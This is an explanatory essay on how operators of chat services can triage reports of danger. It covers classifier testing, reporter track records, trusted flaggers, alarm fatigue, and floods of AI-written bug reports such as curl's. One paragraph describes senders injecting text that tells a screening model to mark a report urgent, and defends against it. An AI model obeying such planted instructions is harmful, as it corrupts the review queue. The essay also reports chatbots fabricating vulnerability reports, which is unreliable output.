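Unlike a word list, a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude can read the whole report with the attached conversation, estimate how serious the danger is and how soon it could occur, and write a summary for the reviewer. It could do this for all 1,000,000 reports in the running example, including the 948,300 that the filter set aside.

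In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a comparable job, judging how misleading posts on X were when users had asked for them to be fact-checked. To test the model, the researchers had 17 trained students label 200 of the posts, with at least six students on each. The model's judgements matched the students' combined verdict 80% of the time, and were largely consistent when the researchers ran it twice on the same posts.

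Newer models would probably do better, but severe threat reports, unlike misleading posts, are very rare, and general improvements in models won't change that. If an operator tested a model on 200 random reports and 0.2% of all reports were genuine emergencies, there would be a 67% chance that the sample contained none. The model could score 99.5% on that test and still miss every real emergency in use.

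A useful test needs many severe cases. If a model catches all of 29 genuine emergencies, the operator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, the operator needs to see it catch all of about 300. Finding 300 in the raw stream would mean reading about 150,000 reports, which would take 15,000 hours. Operators will instead have to collect past emergencies and write realistic new ones, including short, vague and badly spelled messages. They should publish the miss rate for severe cases separately from the overall accuracy.

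An operator could catch more genuine reports by running a language model beside the existing filter and passing on anything that either flags, but reviewers would have far more to read. Suppose the model catches 80% of genuine reports and wrongly flags 20% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the filter's. Together they would miss only 2% of genuine reports, against 10% for the filter alone, and so catch another 160 a week. But false reports passed to reviewers would rise from 49,900 to about 239,500, and reading everything passed on would take about 600 people instead of 129. That is about 119 hours of reading for each additional genuine report. An operator might therefore use this rule only for reports that concern a danger to somebody's life.

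The sender writes the text that the model reads, so they can add a line telling it to treat the report as urgent. Keyword lists have a simpler form of this weakness, since a sender can include words on the list. An operator can limit the damage by letting the model summarise reports or move them up the queue, while a person decides whether to close them.

### What a reporter's record is worth

So far the probability *p* has come from the text of the report. The operator may also know who sent it and whether that person has been right before.

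A simple method starts every reporter at the base rate and adjusts the estimate as reviewers check their reports. For the running example, the operator can begin with what statisticians call a Beta(0.1, 49.9) prior. In effect, the operator credits each newcomer with 50 imaginary past reports, of which 0.1 were genuine, and 0.1 divided by 50 is the base rate of 0.2%. Real results then join the imaginary ones:

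$$\text{estimate} = \frac{0.1 + \text{confirmed reports}}{50 + \text{checked reports}}$$

The last column of the table multiplies the odds from this estimate by 18 to account for the filter, assuming the filter is equally accurate for every kind of reporter.

| Record | Estimate | After passing the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 confirmed out of 4 | 5.7% | 52% |
| 0 confirmed out of 20 | 0.14% | 2.5% |

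A good record after only four reports multiplies the estimated chance that a person's next report is genuine by about 29, while 20 failures in a row lower it by less than a third. Failures change the estimate so little because they are normal. When only one report in 500 is genuine, an ordinary reporter has a 96% chance of being wrong 20 times in a row. A company that ignored people after a few mistaken reports would save little work and would miss the one time they were right.

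The figures depend on the number of imaginary reports. With 500 instead of 50, and the same base rate, three confirmed reports out of four would raise the estimate to only 0.8%, while with five imaginary reports they would raise it to 33%. A large number suits a channel where everyone is about equally reliable, and a small one suits a channel where a few people are usually right and most are usually wrong. An operator can find out which kind of channel it has by checking whether people who were right last year are right again this year.

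Users whose past reports were accurate may not stay accurate. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues cite a 2017 study of LinkedIn data by David Freeman, who found that only a small number of users had a lasting skill at spotting fake accounts. Skill may not carry over between subjects either, so someone who is excellent at reporting spam may still judge threats poorly.

People who report real emergencies are often reporting for the first time. The girl who saw a threat on a friend's phone has never needed the report button before, and a teacher using the public form may not have an account. In the table, the girl's report has a 3.5% chance of being genuine after the filter, compared with 52% for the experienced reporter's, so hers gets about 15 times lower priority if the two are otherwise alike. Its severity puts it ahead of complaints about rudeness, but not ahead of other reports of danger.

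The operator can set a maximum waiting time for every report of danger to life, whoever sent it, and use senders' records only to have some reports read sooner. Disregarding bad records loses little information, because they contain so little. The exception is a person who knowingly sends false accusations, but this calls for evidence of the lie itself, for which a count of unconfirmed reports is a poor substitute.

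### Detective

People can build a track record only if somebody checks their reports, so if reviewers read mainly what trusted people send, a reliable newcomer never gets the chance to earn that trust. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective, designed to address this problem.

In their model, users of a social network can flag news stories as fake. At the end of each day, the algorithm sends a few stories to an expert, and the network blocks those the expert finds to be fake. The algorithm estimates how often each user flags fake stories and how often they leave true ones alone. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a story is fake, counting both the users who flagged it and those who saw it but didn't. It then multiplies that probability by the number of people who have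 yet to see the story, much as the scoring rule multiplies probability by harm.

Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that any algorithm that uses its best current estimate of each user's accuracy can fall further and further behind one that is given the users' true accuracy. In their example, one user is known to be slightly better than a coin toss, and a second is either always right or always wrong, but it isn't known which. An algorithm that works from a fixed best guess can keep following the first user forever, even if the second is always right.

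Detective avoids the trap by adding randomness. Each day it draws an accuracy for each user at random from the range that the evidence so far allows, and chooses stories as if those draws were true. A user with a long record gets nearly the same value each time, but a newcomer's value varies widely. On some days the algorithm therefore gives a newcomer's flags a lot of weight, and the expert's verdict then shows whether that weight was justified.

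The researchers simulated this on a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people, with 25 stories appearing each day and an expert who could check five. Detective performed almost as well as an ideal system given the list of fake stories, and it still worked when most users were spammers. A simpler method that treated all users as 60% accurate got worse as the share of spammers grew.

However, the experiment simulated the behavior of the users in its network, and only the network was real. The simulated spammers were wrong 90% of the time, so an algorithm can use their flags by believing the opposite. Real liars can build a good record first and then use it to make one false accusation believable. About 20% of the stories were fake, which gave the algorithm plenty of successes to learn from. At the running example's base rate of 0.2%, learning who is reliable would take far longer.

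Detective also needs many people to see the same item. A chatbot character that thousands of children talk to meets that condition, as does a fault that many users run into, but a private conversation usually doesn't, because only one person sees it.

### Requests for a Community Note

In X's Community Notes programme, a large crowd of volunteers writes short corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since July 2024, other users have been able to request a note on a post.

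Under the pilot rules in Community Notes' *Request a Note*, users needed a verified phone number and could make five requests a day at first. X might raise that limit if their requests led to helpful notes, or lower it if people didn't agree that the posts needed one. The most successful note writers saw an alert for 24 hours when a post had at least five requests, or one for every 25,000 views if that was more, so a post with a million views needed 40. Gong and Wu (2026) report in *The Effects of Request Alerts* that X lowered the minimum from five to four in June 2025 and later began to take account of each requester's record.

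The minimum of five requests excluded most posts. By May 2025, about 1.7 million users had made 5.9 million requests concerning 2.4 million posts, and Chuai and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the posts had reached the minimum. Nearly half of all requests, about 2.8 million, were for posts below it. Among the English-language posts that reached five requests, 54% received a note, but many of those notes would have appeared anyway. The researchers estimate that requests prompted notes on about 12% of these posts.

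The notes that alerts prompt seem to be good. Gong and Wu compared 54,874 notes by 318 experienced writers and found that 28% of those written under an alert were at some point rated helpful enough to appear, compared with 16% of the others. The advantage was 8 to 20 percentage points after adjusting for differences between writers and topics. However, writers choose which alerts to answer and may pick the posts that are easiest to correct. Gong and Wu also had to infer which posts carried an alert without knowing how many views the posts had.

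Requests also change which subjects get attention. When they received alerts, individual writers covered a wider range of topics, but as a group they moved towards politics and conflict, which already had the most notes. But the political posts that users requested had 29% lower odds of getting a note than other requested posts. Users' requests reflect what they care about, which may not be where the harm is.

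Requiring several requests before review is an easy way to filter reports about public posts, where many people will usually see a serious error. It would be dangerous for a threat that only one person has seen. An AI company could still use this rule for faults in its own system, reviewing an answer sooner when several unconnected users report the same problem, as long as a single report of danger doesn't have to wait for others.

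X's Community Notes gives newcomers a partial say in rating notes, an approach that suits users who don't yet have a track record. In an older version of its rules, the first round of scoring counted all ratings, but the second counted only those from volunteers who had made at least ten ratings and had a helpfulness score of at least 0.66.

### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organisation a *trusted flagger* if it has expertise in a type of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Online platforms must then give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but the platforms still have to judge whether the content is illegal.

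By 6 November 2026, regulators had named 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, 2026). The Bank of Ireland reports financial scams, and the Finnish service Someturva deals with online harassment (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). Platforms had similar arrangements before the law. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms (Radel-Cormann, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, 2026).

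Trusted flagger status creates a lot of work for the organisations that hold it. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed staff at seven of them for *There is literally zero funding*. One organisation spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. After accreditation, the organisations' workload grew but their resources did not, and the platforms' priorities often differed from their own. The seven made up about 15% of the trusted flaggers that existed at the time, and the researchers did not interview the platforms.

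A more serious worry is that platforms may assess priority notices less thoroughly, as two free-expression groups warn in *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026). Even a flagger that is right 95% of the time sends one mistaken notice in 20, and the person whose post is removed has no part in the arrangement between flagger and platform. Reviewers should read priority notices sooner than others, but just as carefully.

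The two groups also want regulators to keep police forces out, because a platform may treat a police notice as an order. In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the Commission to withdraw the plan, and critics note that the Commission's own draft guidelines advise against combining the two roles. The Commission says the proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order, and that it needs the powers to counter people smugglers.

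Published accuracy figures would help decide how much priority to give each flagger. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* asks that regulators encourage platforms to publish the share of notices they act on and reject, with government-linked flaggers counted separately. These figures would measure an organisation's accuracy in the same way that three confirmed reports out of four measures an individual's.

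Article 22 applies to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not clearly oblige OpenAI to give trusted flaggers priority. An AI company could still open its own channel for hospitals, schools and suicide-prevention charities. This would most help people reporting for the first time. A girl who has never filed a report could tell a charity what she saw, and the charity could talk to her and then pass on the report, backed by its own reporting record. Those conversations would need funding. If the AI company pays, the charity may hesitate to report the company's chatbot, and if nobody pays, reports will wait at the charity instead of at the company.

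## What constant false alarms do to the people who answer them

Ranking determines which report a reviewer opens next, but she still has to recognise a genuine one when she reads it. In the running example, each of the 129 reviewers reads about 400 reports a week, of which about 14 are genuine. Weeks of mostly false reports may dull her attention. Researchers have studied this effect, called alarm fatigue, most in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit.

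A death reported in the American press in 2010 made the problem widely known. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### An alarm every eight minutes

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

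Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals, and 88.8% were false. Some came from everyday movement such as toothbrushing, which can shake the electrodes and produce a trace that looks like a deadly rhythm. In one such case, six of the seven recorded signals showed the deadly pattern and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen displayed only two of the six. A reviewer who sees one violent message without the rest of the conversation may likewise be missing the evidence that the alarm is false.

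Many true alarms needed no action either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. That is about one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, which is not far from the one in 500 in the running example.

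A few sources caused a large share of the alarms. A single patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, because the software relied on weak signals from the limb electrodes and ignored a good one from the chest. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 when the limit was 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, and nobody raised the limit. The hospital had also added sound to an alarm that the manufacturer had set to appear as silent text. That alarm went off 4,361 times and was false 95% of the time, and guidelines recommend no treatment even when it is true.

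### How much slower nurses respond

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how the noise affected staff. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a Philadelphia children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm *non-actionable* if it was false or if it was accurate but needed no response. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable.

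The researchers looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child's monitor had given in the previous two hours. These are the response times from their statistical model:

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
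|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw figures from the ward, the median response after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer in the noisiest group, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the quietest. An average or median can therefore hide the delays that matter most.

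Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may have more to do, and the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload. She may also have learned, correctly, that this child's alarms mean nothing. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four of the 36 said it had made them respond faster, so ordinary response times may be longer. The later *Video analysis of factors associated with response time* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) again found slow responses, averaging more than ten minutes, when under 1% of alarms were actionable.

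Most other evidence about alarm fatigue comes from asking nurses how they feel. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition. It identified 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of which were questionnaires, and only two studies used a laboratory. Findings conflict on who suffers most, with one study reporting more fatigue among staff with over ten years' experience and others reporting less. A nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer every one, so a high questionnaire score doesn't show that patients are in more danger.

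### What happened when hospitals cut the alarms

Boston Medical Center ran a six-week trial to reduce alarm noise on a cardiology ward, according to *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation. The principle was that any audible alarm must require immediate action, so the hospital turned some low-level warnings into silent messages and raised others to crisis level.

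The old warnings stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal, so nurses often waited for them to stop, and the alarms went off again and again. Under the new rule, a nurse had to go and either treat the patient or adjust the alarm to suit that patient. A second nurse had to approve any adjustment, but the doctor's order could follow later. The hospital also widened a few limits slightly, for example lowering the low heart-rate limit from 50 beats a minute to 45. Staff replaced the electrodes every day.

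Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000. The hospital bought no new equipment and reported no harm to patients. When it extended the changes to all 310 of its monitored beds outside intensive care, alarms fell by 60%, according to ECRI's *HD Achievement Award Boston Medical*. Both accounts rest on the hospital's own entries for an award, and six weeks on one ward is too short to detect a rise in rare deaths.

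Changing the settings may not be enough to reduce alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that adjusted limits, delayed some alarms, disabled others and retrained the nurses. As its title indicates, these changes did not do enough. Boston also changed who had the authority to fix a bad alarm and what staff expected to happen when an alarm sounded, which may explain part of the difference in results.

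A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about the risk of removing alarms. Many hospitals put pressure pads on beds and chairs that sound when a frail patient gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025), Pu, Stephen and colleagues asked 18 Melbourne wards to use these alarms less or not at all. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to be worth their cost and disruption. They chose two falls per 1,000 occupied bed days, on wards that had about ten falls over the same number of days.

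Wards that cut back had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the trial could only just rule out an increase of two. Wards told to stop had an estimated 0.9 more, and the trial could not rule out an increase of 3.68. Cutting back therefore looks acceptable by the committee's standard, but the effect of stopping is uncertain. Many wards also missed their targets, which makes the comparison less clear. An AI company could copy the method by agreeing in advance how many extra missed reports it would accept, then removing a type of alert from randomly chosen teams.

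### Why people stop answering

Slower responses can have several causes, which call for different remedies. One cause is that people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

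Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. Someone who answers a random quarter of alarms catches only a quarter of the real emergencies. By the threshold rule, she should answer every alarm or none, depending on how harmful a miss would be. In the running example, 3.5% of reports are genuine. If reviewers gave careful attention to a random 3.5% of reports, they would give it to 63 of the 1,800 genuine ones. Nobody in the experiment faced alarms this unreliable, and real reviewers don't choose at random, but the tendency is to answer too few.

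Responding slowly to alarms can also be a sensible response to incentives. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes experiments that used bonuses and penalties to reward people for doing a tracking task well and for reacting quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when warnings were usually right and slowly when they were usually wrong, which was close to the best strategy for the payments offered. A company that rewards reviewers for the number of reports they close will get quick closures, and reminding them to stay alert won't change that much.

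False alarms can also make people stop believing a system's warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this loss of belief, which he called the false alarm effect, in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Someone who distrusts a system may keep ignoring it after it improves, because she no longer checks whether it is right. Breznitz also examined attempts to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. An operator that repairs a faulty filter should likewise tell its reviewers what was wrong and how often the filter is now right, or they may keep treating its flags as they did before the repair.

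Warnings also affect what people do when there is no warning. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use alarm systems, distinguished *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on calmly when it doesn't. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) summarises the expected pattern, in which false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance, and earlier data tend to support it. If a filter passes on too many reports, reviewers will learn to skim them. If it passes on too few, reviewers will start searching through the reports it set aside once they find out, which will leave them less time for the ones it flagged.

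Finally, people overlook rare things even when they are looking straight at them. In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

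At the running example's 3.5%, those results would put the miss rate between 16% and 30%. Reviewers would then overlook 288 to 540 genuine reports a week after opening them, while the filter misses 200. Reading a message is different from searching a picture, so these numbers only suggest that reviewers may miss more genuine reports than the software does.

### Controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alarms don't always have these effects. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five American air traffic facilities. The alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. Of the 497, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close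 more often.

Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they did not depend on the alarm to learn of the danger. The alerts were also right about half the time, far more often than hospital monitor alarms are. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports a much worse rate in West African airspace, where reviewers judged 313 of 315 such alerts over 11 months to be false. The good result from the American facilities can't be assumed to hold there, or in a report queue where 28 of every 29 items are false.

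### From a bell to a queue

A nurse hears an alarm while she is doing something else and has to decide whether to leave it. A reviewer's only task is to open every report, so she can't ignore one as the nurses in Philadelphia could. Fatigue would more likely lead her to read the first two lines, recognise the type of report and close the case. The laboratory work on rare targets probably applies to her work better than the hospital response times do.

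Security analysts are a closer comparison, since they too work through queues of software alerts. In *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, analysts explained that many alerts were technically correct but had an innocent cause, such as a colleague doing legitimate work that resembled an attack. The novelist's murder scene is the same kind of case. Such reports take time to dismiss, and a tired reviewer will be tempted to assume the innocent explanation.

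Reviewers can also become too quick to see threats. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of faces and asked which were threatening. When the researchers made threatening faces rarer, people began to call faces threatening that they would earlier have called neutral. Something similar happened when people judged whether research proposals were ethical. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real threat for days may therefore start escalating angry poems. Rare threats could make reviewers miss more real cases, escalate more harmless ones, or do both in different kinds of case, so an operator has to measure its own reviewers to find out.

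Most research on content moderators concerns distress. No published study appears to measure how many genuine reports moderators miss as genuine reports become a smaller share of the total, and no AI company has published such figures for its reviewers.

### Fewer and better reports for each reviewer

The easiest improvement is to find the few sources that produce most of the false alarms. Suppose one faulty rule, perhaps one that flags song lyrics, produced 45% of the reports reaching reviewers, the same share of alarms that one patient produced in San Francisco. If those reports were all false, removing the rule would cut the queue from 51,700 to about 28,400 and raise precision from 3.5% to 6.3%. The operator should first read a sample of what the rule catches, because some of the text that looks like lyrics may be farewell notes.

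Reviewers will usually notice such a rule before managers do, so they need a quick way to change it. Boston's arrangement, which let a nurse adjust an alarm if a second nurse agreed, would suit a review team. Most Israeli hospitals have let only doctors set alarm limits, which has made it harder to respond promptly to patients' needs, according to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer who has to ask an engineering team for a change and wait a month will keep closing the alerts about lyrics.

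Operators should also show how likely each report is to be genuine. San Francisco's monitors gave the same continuous beeping for ventricular fibrillation alarms, which were right 68% of the time, and ventricular tachycardia alarms, which were right 13% of the time. A nurse used to false tachycardia alarms would be too slow to answer a fibrillation alarm.

However, grading leaves some reviewers with a pile in which genuine reports are even rarer than before. Suppose software could put 900 of the genuine reports in a pile with 900 false ones. Half of that pile would be genuine, but the other pile would hold the remaining 900 genuine reports among 49,900, or 1.8%. Reviewers should take turns at both piles so that nobody spends a week on the second.

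### Planted cases

Airport screeners face the same problem, and software helps them by inserting pictures of guns and knives into X-rays of real bags. The screener marks the weapon and learns immediately whether she was right. An operator could similarly add invented but realistic threats to the review queue, and could also use them to estimate how many genuine reports its staff miss.

To raise the share of threats in the second pile from 1.8% to 10%, the operator would need to add about 4,500 planted reports a week, and reading them would take about 11 more full-time reviewers. If Wolfe's figures carried over, the miss rate would fall from nearly 30% to 16%, and reviewers would catch up to about 125 more genuine reports a week. At that upper figure, each additional catch would take under four hours of reading, compared with 119 hours in the earlier language model example.

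Practice sessions might need less time. In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. A reviewer could start each shift with a few cases, half of them genuine, and see the correct answers. This feedback matters because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a threat during normal work will probably never learn of it.

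The software must reveal that a case is planted before anyone notifies a contact or calls the police. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, and managers should use them for training. If each missed case lowers a reviewer's pay but needless escalations don't, she will escalate everything to protect herself.

### Breaks, rotation and disturbing material

European aviation rules normally allow a screener to look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Nobody has established the right interval for reading reports. A reported conversation can take longer than 20 minutes to understand, so limiting the number of cases between breaks, and adding a pause after each difficult one, may work better than a timer.

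Unlike a nurse answering a false alarm, the reviewer also reads many reports that describe abuse, suicide or plans to kill, often in private accounts by people she can't talk to. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. In a 2021 review of moderators' symptoms and how to help them, Miriah Steiger and her colleagues had to draw on research into other jobs that involve exposure to trauma.

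Platforms can blur images or show them in grey, and hash-matching spares reviewers from looking at many known abuse images. Text is harder to soften. A language model could summarise a graphic passage, but the summary might leave out the one sentence that made the threat real. Reviewers should be able to read the summary first, so they are prepared for the content, and then open the full conversation when the decision depends on it.

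That leaves limits on time. If reports of self-harm and violence take up a fifth of the running example's reviewing hours, 26 people could read them full time, or about 100 could each read them for two hours a day. The second arrangement requires training four times as many people to handle the most serious cases, and each of them gets less practice. But it lets the operator move someone off this work for a month without leaving the queue unattended. Reviewers should be able to ask for that without giving a reason to the manager who sets their targets.

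## Floods of reports, coordinated and machine-written

A review team that can handle its usual number of reports can fail when several times as many arrive. People who maintain free software have already experienced this, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to find a security flaw in a program and write a convincing report. The best-documented case is curl, a program that other software uses to move data over the internet.

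### Rewards and invented flaws

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost 30 years ago and still leads its small team. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and Stenberg (2026) estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the team started a *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays people who report real security flaws. Reporters used the website HackerOne and could earn from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time it ended, the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

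The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from slightly more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 that claimed a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

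Writing a long technical report used to take hours of skilled work, so its detail was some evidence that the writer had found something. A chatbot can now write one in a minute, and the reviewer has to do the checking that the sender skipped. In one week of December 2025, the curl team received 12 reports on HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*.

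The team tried several remedies before it ended payments. It added a question about AI use to the form, but reporters stopped answering it honestly after the first three or four. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. It also shamed them in public, which helped a little. Even honest answers about AI use would have been a poor test of whether a report was true, because a person who writes English badly, or is too upset to write clearly, may ask a chatbot to draft a true report.

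### What happened when the money stopped

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The team also started taking reports on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, instead of HackerOne, and the number of reports dropped substantially in February. But on GitHub the team couldn't label invented reports, publish invalid ones or comment privately, so on 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without payments.

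Ending the rewards probably cut false reports, though other changes may have contributed. The team changed the reward and the website at the same time, so either could explain the drop in February. The return to HackerOne is better evidence because the invented reports did not come back, but AI tools were improving during the same months, which would also have reduced them. HackerOne's own figures show that other projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had no comparable rise in 2025, so money alone doesn't attract a flood. A member of the audience at Stenberg's talk in February said that their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

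From about March a different flood arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, and that almost every report now showed signs of AI help. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, which was four to five times the 2024 rate and double that of 2025. If 2024 counts as 100 reports, the change looks roughly like this:

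| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15 | 11 or fewer | 70 |
| Everything else | 85 | 214 or more | 380 |

The share of reports that were valid was back to normal, but the team was in more trouble than before, because a confirmed report requires more work than a false one. The team has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, publish an advisory and discuss all of this with the person who found it. A better filter can't reduce that work, because it is meant to let valid reports through. Stenberg wrote in May that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single update, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

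The curl team then closed its channel for vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Despite expectations of a backlog, only seven reports came in the first week after the form reopened, and one of them described a new, minor vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* and the weekly messages that followed it.

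The team was also lucky with the timing. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and shipped a fix on 14 October. If she had reported it on 1 July, nobody would have opened the report for more than a month. Tong had used OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches free software for flaws. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November the same service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, so 91% of the findings were real faults.

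The load has not eased in late 2026. Stenberg writes that invented reports are practically gone, but that a high volume of good ones is a much harder problem. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report minor flaws on a public page, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in the past few years were less severe than that. Criminals can read the page too, but the team accepts this because the flaws on it are not terrible. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

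A chat service should expect the same change. As chatbots get better at helping people write complaints, more reports will describe a real but trivial fault at great length and in alarming terms. Because these reports are true, filtering out false ones won't shorten the queue. The operator has to sort by harm, and may have to tell some people that they are right but that it will not act. Stenberg asks reporters to start with a short paragraph, written by a human, that says what is wrong, and then to provide a *reproducer*, a small program that makes the flaw appear. A chat service can adapt this by limiting the length of the first box in its report form and using the attached conversation as the reproducer.

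### How groups use a report button against someone

Nobody appears to have organised curl's flood. In *mass reporting*, by contrast, people work together to report a person or post so that the platform takes it down. In July 2021 Facebook removed a Vietnamese group called E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to BusinessWorld. That December Meta (2021) described another Vietnamese network, which falsely reported activists and government critics. Most of its members used real or duplicate accounts, and they sent hundreds or sometimes thousands of complaints about a target. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as the target, so they could report the real account as the impostor.

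In a coordinated campaign, an organiser posts a link and tells members which report category to choose, and each member files a report. Every report looks ordinary on its own. The attack works if the platform reacts automatically to the number of reports. If a platform hides any post that receives 50 reports, for example, 50 accounts can hide anyone's posts.

Such a rule also fails when nobody is attacking. If one viewer in 20,000 reports a harmless post by mistake, a post with a million views collects 50 reports and disappears. A genuine threat that only 30 people have seen can't reach 50. Raising the limit to 500 would make an attack ten times as much work, but it would also leave more genuine threats online.

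Some people misuse a report form without expecting a removal. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) studied a project that took harassment reports from the public. Some senders filed false reports against accounts to draw the reviewers' attention to their side of a dispute, often as intimidation. Others used the form to insult and threaten the reviewers.

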